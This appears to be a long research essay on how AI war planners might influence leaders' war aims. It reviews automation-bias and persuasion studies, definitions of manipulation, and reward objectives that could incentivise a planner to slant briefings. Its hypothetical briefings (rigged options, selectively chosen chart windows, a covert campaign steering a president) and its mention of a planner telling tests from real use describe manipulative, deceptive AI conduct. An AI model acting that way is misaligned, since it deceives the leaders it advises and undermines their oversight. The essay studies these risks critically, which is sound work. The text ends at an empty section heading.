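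Most of these experiments lack a human comparison group. Payne cites an earlier comparison in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts facing the same crisis between the United States and China. His own game had no human players, so it cannot show whether people given the same escalation ladder, opponents and deadlines would have held back. Leaders have not used nuclear weapons since 1945, but their real decisions are not directly comparable to moves in a game.

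The evidence suggests that a particular model with particular instructions and options will often lean one way, sometimes strongly, and that changing the model, the instructions or the options can reverse the lean. It does not show that AI planners are hawkish in general. The newest models in these experiments are Payne's three, and their developers have already released successors, so it is risky to assume that today's planners lean as any of these models did.

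### Friend or foe

Studies of people start from two opposite errors. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when there is good reason to rely on it. Both have led to deaths. In 2003 Patriot missile batteries were involved in two accidents that killed three people, partly because automated systems failed and partly because crews habitually relied on the automatic settings. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after its crew overrode a combat system that, according to Kahn and colleagues, had identified the plane correctly.

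Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), the largest of the studies, covered 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, and some then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident.

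A minister who has used a chatbot for a year but never looked into how it works could well fall in the middle of that curve. This is a guess, since the survey sampled the general public.

In 2025, researchers gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Each person had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten aircraft from the shape of its wings and tail. They gave a first answer, usually received advice, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human, whether it was thoroughly tested or still in testing, and whether its advice was right.

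| In the easier trials with AI advice | West Point cadets | Young public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Did not follow the AI's correct advice | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) |

The first row gives wrong advice as a share of all these trials, including those where the AI was right. In trials with wrong advice, Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets followed it 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent, after adjusting for age, sex, skill and knowledge of AI. Cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, but whether the adviser was a machine made little difference to them.

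The second row may be weaker evidence of algorithm aversion than it looks, because the table seems to include trials in which the cadet's first answer already matched the AI's. With 236 cadets, five easier trials each and AI advice in four of nine conditions, one would expect about 524 easier trials with AI advice, close to the 516 in the table. Many of the 229 cases may therefore be cadets who were right, heard the AI agree and kept their answer. This casts doubt on Kahn and colleagues' conclusion that people were much more likely to discount good advice than to accept bad advice. They also caution that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer.

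The cadets' lower automation bias is better supported, but its cause is uncertain. In the practice round, cadets got 77 percent right and the public got 52 percent, which is about what guessing would produce with two possible answers. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. But the difference in automation bias remained after adjusting for practice scores, and Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training in decision-making and AI is a likely explanation, though they cannot prove it. The two surveys were also three years apart, and fewer than half of the invited cadets took part.

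### Strike recommendations in the Israeli military

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports two experiments in a setting closer to combat, with 2,015 Israeli military personnel and a close replica of an AI system that recommends targets. The abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes strong evidence of algorithm aversion, or distrust of the system, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage.

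Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, describes in more detail what appears to be the same study, which he ran with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI system, but giving them more detailed information closed the gap. Shereshevsky found no sign of automation bias, which he says legal scholars have often assumed without testing. He warns that this is one study with clear limits.

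The finding fits poorly with press reports from Gaza that Israeli operators approved the suggestions of Lavender, a system that identifies suspected militants, in as little as 20 seconds. People may behave more carefully in a study than in a war. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. If so, operators could have followed the machine because the rules required it, whatever they thought of it.

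### Why the results point in different directions

The cadet and strike experiments differ in the consequences of an error, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Misreading a silhouette in a survey harms nobody, but approving a strike that kills civilians would be a grave act even in an imagined war. Refusing the machine's advice to strike was the cautious choice. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame others more for harmful actions than for harmful failures to act, which may help explain why the participants hesitated.

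A war cabinet that rejects an AI planner's advice is not necessarily being cautious. If the planner forecasts that an offensive will fail and ministers go ahead because they distrust it, algorithm aversion would enlarge the war. It could also keep a government attached to an old aim that the planner had correctly forecast to be out of reach. Distrust would protect leaders from a planner's slant, but would also lead them to reject some of its good advice.

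People also made more automation errors when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied, according to a review by Lyell and Coiera that Kahn and colleagues cite. It is partly sensible to trust a reliable adviser more, but leaders would then be less likely to catch a slanted assessment from a planner that had been right for a year than from one with a mixed record. In the aircraft experiment, the advice was right or wrong at random, and participants had no time to learn how reliable the adviser was.

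Explanations seem to help, though perhaps not always. In the Israeli experiments, explanations reduced aversion and, according to the abstract, led people to evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully. Kahn and colleagues warn, citing other research, that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Removing a commander's doubts is an improvement only if the doubts were mistaken. A fair test would give people good explanations for bad recommendations and see whether they still caught the error.

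Judging by the cadets, training probably reduces automation bias, but organisations can undo its effect. If a headquarters orders its staff to accept anything the software rates above 80 percent, even the best-trained officer will pass on its errors. Kahn and colleagues make the same point about operating procedures. They treat this danger as separate from automation bias because whoever wrote the rule made the mistake.

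### Advice that argues

In the aircraft and strike experiments, people mostly decided whether to accept a verdict. An AI strategic planner would also give reasons and could answer questions, so research on persuasion is relevant, though almost none of it concerns war.

In an experiment published in 2025 by Jillian Fisher and colleagues, about 300 American Democrats and Republicans talked to a chatbot that the researchers had given a liberal slant, a conservative slant or none. Participants formed opinions on unfamiliar subjects, including unilateral action in foreign policy, and then divided a city's budget as if they were its mayor. On average they moved towards the chatbot's slant, even when it went against their own party. Those who said they knew more about AI moved less, which fits the cadet results.

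The people drafting a war plan may be as open to influence as the leader who reads it. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked about 1,500 people to write on whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them a writing assistant that favoured one side. The assistant changed what people wrote and the beliefs they reported in a survey afterwards. A staff officer who drafts an assessment with a slanted model could come to share the slant and then defend it in person to a minister who trusts the officer.

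Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published a much larger study in 2025, with almost 77,000 people in Britain, 19 language models and more than 700 political issues. Instructions made models up to 27 percent more persuasive, and additional training up to 51 percent. Both mattered more than a model's size or tailoring its messages to the listener. Changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In June 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI systems could out-persuade human experts.

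These effects would probably be smaller on a head of government. The participants were mostly strangers in a single short session, often discussing subjects they had no firm view on. A president has held opinions on the war for months and hears from advisers who disagree. But the president could consult a planner throughout the war, and may have few independent facts to check its answers against.

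### From a strike to a war aim

None of the experiments described here asked a minister, a general or a head of government to choose or revise a war aim with an AI system's help. Some West Point cadets may become generals decades from now, but Kahn and colleagues say researchers still need to test mid- and late-career officers. They also cite Paul Lushenko's surveys of the American military, which cover trust in AI and its proper use. *Computer says war*, the introduction to a journal issue on AI and the decision to go to war, still describes AI's influence on such decisions as a prospect.

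The gap is partly due to method. Researchers can count how often people follow bad advice about whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile, because that question has a correct answer. The choice of a war aim has no correct answer to check against. If a president drops the demand for the whole province after reading a planner's assessment, the change could be automation bias or good judgement. Comparing presidents who had the planner with presidents who did not could help show which, but a real war has only one president to study.

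The aircraft experiment probably also understates AI's influence in one respect, because its participants gave an answer before they saw the advice. In the earlier study of AI summaries and product reviews, whatever people saw first anchored their judgement. A leader usually sees the assessment first, and so may have no prior answer to defend.

Algorithm aversion also depends on people knowing that advice comes from a machine. The Israeli participants could hold back from following the AI system's recommendations because the researchers told them which ones those were. Once a model's estimate has passed through a headquarters and an officer has signed it, a minister may take it for the staff's own work and so have no special reason to doubt it.

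Even a low rate of following bad advice can add up over a war. Suppose that one weekly briefing in ten pushes the wrong way, and that a well-trained leader gives in to 8 percent of those, about the cadets' adjusted rate. The chance of giving in would be 0.8 percent a week. Over two years, or 104 briefings, the chance that it happens at least once is

$$1 - 0.992^{104} \approx 0.57$$

The calculation assumes that each week is independent and uses a rate from an experiment with aircraft silhouettes, so 57 percent is not a forecast. One lapse does not necessarily change an aim, and a leader can correct it the following week. But some decisions, such as widening the war to a second country, are hard to reverse.

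An AI planner might change what leaders want even if nobody trusts it too much. Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany argue that armed forces have often held back from attacking every lawful target, partly because they could not find or strike them all. In Shereshevsky's illustration, human analysts might identify a hundred targets in a year, while an AI system produces fifty a day. Shereshevsky and Shany worry that this limit on destruction would weaken even if every strike were lawful. Their argument is theoretical and concerns restraint in fighting, not war aims. Still, a government that can suddenly strike fifty new targets a day might start to consider aims it had ruled out when it could strike two a week.

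## When influence on leaders is legitimate and when it is manipulation

An AI war planner that never changed a leader's mind would be useless. If an offensive has failed, the government needs to know, and the news should affect what it tries next. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of software that chooses the order of maths exercises. The software's purpose is to change what students believe, so a version that never influenced them would teach nothing. Treating all intentional influence by AI systems as manipulation, as some researchers have proposed, would forbid a war planner's honest warnings as well as its slanted briefings.

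A government therefore needs some way to tell acceptable influence from manipulation. AI researchers and philosophers have proposed several ways to do this, and scholars of civil-military relations have argued for decades about what generals owe the politicians they advise. These arguments concern how influence ought to work, and nobody has reported applying them to an AI planner in a real war.

### The same scores for a deception and a warning

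In the earlier example of a war over a border town, the planner raised its score with a briefing that exaggerated the threat and drew ministers into a march on the enemy's capital. If the threat were real and the briefing accurate, ministers could give the same monthly ratings, so no one could tell from the scores whether a briefing was accurate or exaggerated.

Carroll and colleagues, whose model the example uses, conclude that a designer sometimes cannot identify the right objective from the mathematics alone. The designer could add facts to the model, such as whether each statement in a briefing was true, and score false statements lower. But the designer would first have to decide how much truth matters and whether a true but incomplete briefing is acceptable.

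### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll, Chan and colleagues find that existing definitions of manipulation draw on four features: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

Engineers can check whether a planner has an incentive to influence leaders by drawing a diagram of causes and effects and looking for a path from its briefings, through what leaders want, to its score. The diagram is hard to draw correctly for a complex system. Finding an incentive helps engineers prevent manipulation, but it does not show whether a particular briefing was manipulative, since a planner may not act on the incentive and a briefing can be slanted for other reasons.

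Requiring intent is meant to distinguish a pattern of behaviour from an accident. Carroll, Chan and colleagues count a system as intending a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. They also describe a stricter test by Hal Ashton, under which a system intends a result if it had an alternative, could observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause it, and benefited from it. Foresight is the hardest condition to check, because a language model's expectations about the world are hard to extract from its billions of parameters.

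Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. In 2019, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum made it central to their definition of manipulation as hidden influence that intentionally exploits weaknesses in how someone makes decisions. A coerced person knows what is happening and gives in because the alternatives are worse, while a persuaded person knows and agrees. A manipulated person doesn't see how the influence works.

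Asking people whether they noticed being influenced is an unreliable test, because the question can prompt them to say yes and because they may not have noticed. In the earlier experiment with a slanted writing assistant, fewer than 30 percent of participants detected the slant, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on AI risks.

A better test of manipulation might be whether the influence still works once it is revealed. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people sought advice from a language model that was secretly pursuing a harmful objective. Some used an interface that labelled the model's tactics, explained them and named its hidden incentives. Their beliefs moved 78 percent less towards the model's objective than those of people without the labels, so much of the influence seems to have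 depended on concealment. But every participant talked to a manipulative model, so the experiment does not show whether such warnings would also make people resist honest advice. The paper also cites earlier research in which people who learned of an adviser's bias gave the biased advice too much weight.

Covertness can mislead in both directions. A president who has never seen the planner's formula for fuel consumption is unaware of something that shapes every plan, yet nobody would call the formula manipulative. In the other direction, a planner could write openly that history despises leaders who settle for half a province. The president would see exactly what the sentence was doing and might still feel its pull. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), a paper on the terms of the European Union's AI law, treats covertness as a good stand-in for manipulation on average that backfires in some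 cases. (The law itself exempts systems used only for military purposes.)

We can test whether influence harmed someone by asking whether they would have been better off overall without it. This requires a view of what "better off" means, which is what people in a dispute over war aims disagree about. A minister who wants the whole province and a minister who wants the war to end would give opposite answers about the same briefing.

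### Reasons, self-direction and limits on change

Other criteria describe good influence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contrasts manipulation with rational persuasion, which uses honest and rational arguments so that people authentically endorse their new beliefs, though it notes that researchers disagree about where the line falls. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) includes a more practical condition, that rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's scrutiny. A government could test this by having its most sceptical official review the briefing before the president reads it.

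That test finds bad arguments more easily than missing facts, because a sceptic may have no way to know what the planner left out. The criterion may also be too strict. Carroll, Chan and colleagues point out that most smokers learn nothing new from graphic pictures of the effects of smoking, which work on their emotions, yet the pictures do not seem clearly manipulative. A photograph of a shelled town might likewise help a president grasp what a casualty figure means.

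In a 2023 series of essays on what she calls the value change problem, Nora Ammann asks when a change in someone's values is legitimate. Roughly, her test is whether the process leaves people able to direct how their own values develop. A president who visits a field hospital and comes back wanting a ceasefire has changed through an experience they can reflect on and discuss. If a planner instead persuades the president to dismiss every adviser who doubts the war, the president becomes less able to notice a mistake and change course, even if each argument for dismissal was sound. The weakness of this criterion is that freely made choices in war also close off options. Invading a second country, for example, is hard to undo however openly the cabinet debated it.

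Kanwal and Tran avoid judging the process and limit the amount of change. They compare a person's preferences with how those preferences would have developed under some baseline, and set one limit on the total difference and another on the difference at any step:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta_t \le B \quad \text{and} \quad \Delta_t \le \delta_{\max}$$

Here Δ_t is the distance at step t between the person's expected preferences with the AI system and those under the baseline. B is the total distance allowed, and δ_max is the most allowed at one step.

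For the hypothetical war over the coastal province, we could measure the president's aim as the percentage of the province they insist on recovering. Suppose the president would keep demanding 100 percent without the planner, and the gap between that demand and their actual one is limited to 10 points in any month (δ_max) and 60 points added up over all months (B). An honest report that persuades the president to settle for 35 percent opens a gap of 65 points, which breaks both limits in a single month. A slanted report could keep the president's demand six points away from what it would otherwise have been for ten months without breaking either limit.

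Kanwal and Tran's formula for the single-step limit measures the gap from the baseline, although they present it as a limit on speed. A president who drifted two points a month would break a limit of 10 in the sixth month, even though no single month's change was large. A lasting change also counts again every month, however good the reasons for it.

The choice of baseline matters more than either limit. If the baseline is a competent human staff that would have delivered the same bad news in the same month, the honest report creates no gap. Kanwal and Tran leave the baseline and the limits open, but they suggest that a fair comparison in education might be a human tutor. For a war planner, that suggests a comparison with a good human staff.

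They also propose a separate rule for beliefs, that factual errors affecting people's preferences should not grow over time. This rule would catch the exaggerated threat in the border-town example. It might miss an omission, because a planner that fails to mention something the president never knew does not increase the president's error.

### What generals owe presidents

Human military advisers have faced this problem for as long as politicians have relied on them. In *The Soldier and the State* (1957), Samuel Huntington gives officers three duties to the state: to represent its military needs, to advise on the military implications of alternative courses of action, and to carry out the government's decisions even when they strongly disagree. In return, in his account, politicians leave military matters to the officers.

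Peter Feaver argues in *Armed Servants* (2003) that civilians have a right to be wrong. A general who thinks the president is making a terrible mistake should say so and then obey, because voters gave the president the job of deciding which risks the country will run. Feaver describes the military as an employee who knows more about the work than the employer does. The military can cheat, for example, by inflating the estimated cost of an operation so that the president rejects it.

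Eliot Cohen's *Supreme Command* (2002) studies Lincoln, Clemenceau, Churchill and Ben-Gurion. Cohen thinks they succeeded partly because they ignored the division of labour that Huntington recommended. They questioned their generals persistently, including about technical matters. Cohen calls this an unequal dialogue, in which both sides speak bluntly and often and the politician has the final word.

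All three want advisers to be candid and politicians to decide, but for different reasons. The difference matters if a machine might one day judge a war better than a president. Nielsen (2001), in *Political Control over the Use of Force*, reads Clausewitz as favouring political control over operations, with no clear limit, because it makes strategy more effective. On that view, a planner that proved more effective than politicians would weaken the case for leaving decisions to them. It wouldn't affect Feaver's argument, which rests on who answers to the voters. Clausewitz could still reply that the purpose of a war, in Nielsen's reading, is the peace the politicians want, and a planner can't be better at achieving that peace until somebody has said what it is.

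Feaver's principle that leaders have a right to be wrong applies most easily to AI planners, because it doesn't depend on what the adviser is. The norm of candour applies too, and may be easier to check in a machine, since officials can rerun it. Huntington's rule that officers advise from a military point of view is harder to apply, because a planner that ranks three campaigns has to weigh deaths against territory, which is a political judgement even when it is written into a formula. The planner could instead report each campaign's deaths, duration and territory separately and leave the weighing to the president.

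Other parts of the tradition depend on the adviser being a person. Huntington trusts officers with military matters partly because they belong to a profession with its own training and standards, but a language model belongs to no such profession. Feaver expects politicians to keep officers honest by monitoring and punishing them. Officials can monitor an AI planner closely and replace it, but it has no career to lose. Cohen's dialogue works partly because generals who disagree with the president risk dismissal. When a general is willing to take that risk to say that an offensive will fail, the president learns something from that willingness. An AI planner takes no such risk, and its answer may change if the president asks the same question in a more hopeful tone.

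Leaders can't transfer responsibility for their decisions to an AI planner. *Computer says war* argues that language models only imitate reasoning, and warns that leaders who forget this may treat the model as answerable for its advice and excuse themselves. Researchers dispute the claim about reasoning, but the warning holds either way, because no parliament can hold an AI planner to account for a war. If a government wants someone to be answerable for the advice, a person has to adopt it as their own.

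### Five briefings

We can compare the criteria by applying them to five hypothetical briefings, all from the fourth month of the war over the coastal province.

In the sourced report, the planner concludes that the army can't recover the whole province within the year. Recovering it would take two more years and kill 30,000 more people. The army is short of shells, and even if allies doubled their deliveries, the campaign would take another sixteen months. The report includes its sources, ranges for its estimates and one intelligence agency's dissent. The president settles for the port and the coast road.

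The incomplete report reaches the same conclusion, and every sentence in it is true, but it leaves out the shell shortage. The president again settles for the port and the road, without learning that more shells could have shortened the war by eight months.

In the rigged menu, the planner's favoured option, a new offensive to take the whole province, appears between an invasion of the enemy's capital and an evacuation of the province within a week. The army has too few troops for the invasion, and there are too few ships for the evacuation. The menu omits both problems, and the president chooses the offensive.

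The planner forecasts fewer deaths under a ceasefire over three months, but fewer under a new offensive over eighteen months. It prints only the eighteen-month chart because that chart supports continuing the war.

In the secret peace campaign, the planner opens every report with casualties and holds back news of advances until the following report. It never mentions either practice. After several months the president accepts a ceasefire that saves 30,000 lives.

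| Criterion | Sourced report | Incomplete report | Rigged menu | Chosen window | Secret peace campaign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden influence | Allowed | Barred if deliberate | Barred if deliberate | Unclear | Barred |
| Rational persuasion | Allowed | Barred | Barred | Unclear | Barred |
| Harm | Allowed | Depends on the result | Depends on the result | Depends on the result | Allowed |
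| Leader directs own change | Allowed | Barred | Unclear | Unclear | Barred |
| Limits on change | Barred | Barred | Allowed | Allowed | Barred |
| Norms for human advisers | Allowed | Barred | Barred | Barred | Barred |

The table leaves out incentives because they depend on how engineers trained the planner, not on what the briefing contains.

The row on limits assumes that the president would have kept the original aim without the planner. On that assumption, the limits bar the honest report and allow the rigged menu and the chosen window, the two briefings that prolong the war by slanting the choice. If the president would otherwise have begun talks that month, the limits allow the honest report and bar the other two. Before a government could judge any briefing by such limits, it would have to determine what the president would have done without the planner, which it cannot observe.

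The criteria differ on accidental omissions. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's definition of manipulation requires intent, so it would not cover a report that lost its paragraph about shells to a length limit, even though the president would be just as uninformed as if the omission were deliberate. Norms for human advisers are stricter, since a staff officer who forgot to mention the shell shortage would have failed the president without deceiving anyone.

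The chosen window is the hardest of the five to classify. The chart is accurate, and "eighteen months" is printed on its axis, so a careful president could ask for a different period. But the president can't see the reason for the choice. Carroll, Chan and colleagues note that true statements can mislead through what they imply, as when someone who doesn't want you to board a plane tells you about recent crashes. A chart in an official briefing implies that the staff chose the period for a good reason.

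Disagreement is sharpest over the secret peace campaign. Judged only by its result, it did much good and no harm. But Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, observes that influence with good aims can still use manipulative means, and that it remains ethically problematic if it bypasses reasoning or consent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that many ethicists regard manipulation as harmful in itself because manipulated people are not in control of their own behaviour. On that view, the ceasefire's benefits would have to outweigh this harm, which is left out when the campaign is judged only by its result.

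Someone who cares only about lives could reply that saving 30,000 of them matters more than a president's right to read the news in its proper order. But the claim that a ceasefire saves lives was also a forecast, and the planner's secrecy kept anyone from challenging it. If the enemy had used the ceasefire to rearm, the same method would have led to a worse war. Officials who discovered the campaign would also have reason to distrust the next honest warning. Secret steering is therefore dangerous as a general practice, even towards peace. These arguments have less force when the planner is right and nobody finds out, and the objection to steering then rests mainly on the president's right to decide.

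The norms for human advisers seem the most useful of the criteria for judging briefings. The test is whether the leader received what a conscientious adviser would have provided. It gives a clear verdict on all five briefings, and it doesn't require anyone to work out the planner's intent or predict how the war will end. Its weakness is that conscientious advisers disagree about what to include, especially when they have only two pages.

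### Every summary leaves something out

One objection is that an incomplete report is just a summary. Any two-page assessment omits nearly everything, and every chart has to cover some period. If selecting information were always manipulation, staff could not brief anyone without manipulating them.

The objection succeeds against any criterion that condemns all selection, but a government can still ask whether the planner follows a rule that ignores which aim the selection helps. Suppose officials examine the planner's last twenty forecasts. A three-month window would have favoured the offensive in ten of them, and an eighteen-month window in the other ten. If the planner used three months in nine of the first ten and eighteen months in nine of the second, it is choosing windows that favour the offensive. A planner that always used eighteen months would not show that pattern.

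A fixed rule can still be slanted, since always using eighteen months may favour offensives throughout a war. So the president also needs to know the rule and be able to ask for another. The planner should disclose the editorial choices that would change its recommendation if made differently, which it can look for by rerunning its analysis. The president doesn't need to review the rest. Adding the shell shortage to the incomplete report would probably not have changed the conclusion that the province was out of reach within a year, but it would have given the president a reason to ask allies for shells. A test based only on the conclusion would have missed the omission.

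### Can a planner intend to mislead?

Definitions of manipulation that require intent are hard to apply to AI planners. A general who picks a misleading chart has a motive that others might learn from colleagues, diaries or an inquiry, but an AI planner may have no motive in that sense. Klenk asks how we should judge influence that no human intention explains.

One response is to look at behaviour. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest that a system's behaviour looks planned if it adapts in ways that maintain or increase its influence on someone. Engineers could test the choice of window this way by telling the planner, in a simulation, that this president skips charts and reads only the text. If the planner then moves the eighteen-month comparison into the opening paragraph whenever the comparison favours the offensive, it is probably steering. If it leaves the chart where it was, the window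 is more likely a habit learned from old documents. The test would be weaker if the planner could tell a simulation from a real briefing.

Another response is to drop the requirement of intent. American law requires intent for market manipulation but British law does not, as Carroll, Chan and colleagues note in their survey of regulation. They warn that a definition without intent may cover too much, including harmful behaviour that a system produces once by chance while trying out actions in training. The two responses serve different purposes for a government. The president can decide whether to rely on the incomplete report without knowing why it omits the shell shortage, but engineers need to know the reason to decide whether to fix a length limit or withdraw the planner.

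### If the president is glad afterwards

Influence can be improper even if the person later approves of it. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant, trained to maximise her future satisfaction, learns that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied, though she would have been horrified by this outcome when she made the request.

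Kanwal and Tran include later approval among their constraints. They would limit how dissatisfied a person may be with the whole course of events, judged by the preferences that person holds at the end. Someone may resent a hard truth for a week and be grateful for it a year later, so a rule that counted only immediate reactions would penalize honest advisers. But the planner may have helped shape the preferences the person holds at the end. In the border-town example, a cabinet that had come to want a new government next door would look back on the slanted briefing with approval, and the planner would do better on this measure the more thoroughly it had changed the ministers' preferences.

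Later regret is just as unreliable. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, includes a checklist for telling distorted values from genuinely refined ones. Signs of distortion include accepting a moral view with discomfort and later disowning it, feeling "talked into" it, and resenting having left the judgement to the AI. The checklist requires explicit evidence that the AI caused the change, so that it isn't blamed for every regret. But people don't complain about influence they don't notice, so the checklist will miss the most successful manipulation. The sourced report could also lead to regret without manipulation, if the president settled for the port and the enemy attacked again two years later.

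Leaders also have more reason than Alice to approve of what happened. A president who sent 20,000 soldiers to their deaths for a wider aim would find it painful to admit that the aim came from a slanted chart, and opponents would use the admission in the next election. The president's approval may therefore reflect those pressures more than the merits of the briefing.

A leader's approval of a new aim counts for more once the leader knows how the change came about. Officials could show the president both the three-month and eighteen-month forecasts, explain why the planner printed only one, and ask whether the president still wants to continue. If so, there is good reason to keep the new aim. That would not make the original briefing acceptable, just as a patient's gratitude does not excuse a surgeon who operated without consent. Telling the president afterward also comes too late for decisions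 that the government can't reverse.

Asking beforehand avoids much of the difficulty. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest asking people how they want a system to influence them, and checking afterwards whether they approve of the result. On the first day of a war, a president could tell the planner to make the strongest case against the current aim every month. The president would have knowingly asked for these one-sided briefings. It is harder to see how a president could consent in advance to a secret campaign like the one for peace. A president can perhaps give up their own claim to unslanted reports, but the soldiers and voters who suffer the war's consequences rely on those reports too, and they would not have consented.

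## Training objectives meant to stop a planner from steering aims

Engineers could try to prevent manipulation by training a planner on an objective that gives it nothing to gain from changing what ministers want. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives that differ in whose judgement counts when people's preferences change. They found that each one either rewards influence that people may not want or is so cautious that the system often does nothing. Their comparison is mathematical, and nobody has reported training a war planner on any of the eight for this purpose.

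The border-town war from the earlier example can serve as a test. A cabinet that wants only the town scores a month of the limited campaign 6 and a month of the wider campaign −5. A cabinet that wants to topple the enemy government scores them 1 and 10. The wider campaign comes with a slanted briefing, which permanently shifts the cabinet from the limited aim to the wider one, starting the following month.

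In the formulas below, r_t(θ) is the score that a cabinet in cognitive state θ would give to month t, θ_t is the cabinet's actual state in that month, and H is the number of months, here twelve. Training searches for the policy that maximizes the formula's expected value.

### The cabinet as judge

Real-time reward, which lets the cabinet of each month score that month, is the objective that favoured slanting by 105 points to 72. Final reward lets the cabinet at the end of the war score all of it:

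$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r_t(\theta_H)$$

The argument for final reward is that people often judge better in hindsight. But the planner helps to shape that judgement, as it does a leader's later approval. If it slants its briefing from the start, the final cabinet wants to topple the enemy government and gives the year 120 points, compared with 72 for an honest year. Slanting raises the score even in a one-month war, from 6 points to 10, because the cabinet has changed its aim by the time it gives its score. Under real-time reward, slanting took four months to give the planner a higher total.

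Myopic reward counts only the current month:

$$r_t(\theta_t) \quad \text{for each month } t \text{ separately}$$

The cabinet that wants the town gives the planner 6 for an honest month and −5 for a slanted one, so the planner stays honest. Training cannot reward the planner for changing ministers' minds now to get higher scores later. But it also cannot reward building up ammunition this month so that next month's attack succeeds, which is a serious defect in a strategic planner. If somebody else persuades the ministers to fight the wider war, the planner will score 10 rather than 1 by going along with them.

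Which of these objectives a real system resembles can depend on what counts as a step. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the usual training of chatbots on people's ratings looks like final reward if each step is a token (a word or piece of a word). The rater scores the response after reading all of it, and by then the response has helped to form the rater's opinion. If each step is a whole reply, the same training looks myopic. So a planner built on such a model could have learned to win over its reader within a single briefing, although nobody trained it to plan further ahead.

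### Holding the planner to one aim

Initial reward makes the first cabinet the judge of the whole war:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r_t(\theta_0)$$

The honest year earns 72 points and the slanted year earns −60. This seems to solve the problem, because a planner that ignores later aims should have no reason to change them.

The problem arises when ministers change their minds for a good reason. Suppose they learn in month six that the enemy really is massing for a second invasion, and they adopt the wider aim. The planner's objective still assigns 6 to a month of the limited campaign and −5 to a month of the wider one. The planner therefore gains 11 points for every month in which it can persuade the ministers to return to the limited campaign, however sound their reasons for leaving it.

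Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in, adapting a term from debates about whether advanced AI could freeze the values of a whole society. In one of their examples, a robot helps a player in the cooking game Overcooked. The player initially cares only about delivering plates, but would come to enjoy handling onions after trying it. A robot that maximised the player's initial reward would have an incentive to stop the player from ever putting an onion in a pot. Similarly, a planner could leave out of its reports whatever might prompt ministers to reconsider their aim. Updating the judge from time to time might not help, because a cabinet that had been kept from reconsidering could restate its old aim.

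Initial reward can also push people away from their first aim. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant scored by that ambition would urge him into poetry and keep him there. Similarly, a cabinet might enter a war wanting to occupy the enemy's capital, then want only to leave once it had done so. A planner scored by the original aim would keep arguing for the occupation, though no minister still wanted it.

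With privileged reward, the designers choose one cognitive state, θ*, and use its scores throughout:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r_t(\theta^*)$$

The honest year scores higher if they choose the limited aim (72 to −60), and the slanted year scores higher if they choose the wider aim (120 to 12). The objective works well if they choose the aim well, which is the difficult part.

Philosophers have suggested judging by what an ideal version of the person would say. Richard Brandt described such an observer as "fully informed and vividly imaginative, impartial, in a calm frame of mind". Few war cabinets have met that description, so engineers would have to guess what an ideal cabinet would say.

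Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people hold momentary wants, practical goals, long-term commitments and abstract values all at once, and that these can conflict. Designers could also train a planner to put a value, such as the country's security, ahead of whatever aim ministers hold that month. But either campaign could be defended as serving security, so the planner would have to decide which one did, and that decision would set the war aim.

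Designers might also try to infer the right aim from the cabinet's past decisions. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, prove some limits on this when the person observed is still learning what works. They consider, among others, a "no-regret" learner, whose average shortfall from the best possible choice shrinks towards zero over time. An observer can learn this learner's best action well enough by predicting, at each step, that it is whatever the learner did last. But no method can recover the full set of scores for every such learner.

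In the border war, an observer might therefore learn that ministers prefer the limited campaign, but not whether they would score the wider one −5 or 5. A planner needs that score to weigh a better chance of taking the town against some risk of a wider war. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also get better results for a different kind of learner, who chooses better options more often and whose estimates become accurate over time. Both models assume that experience reveals one true reward function, which a cabinet whose aims shift with its briefings may not have.

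### Comparing with a cabinet that has no planner

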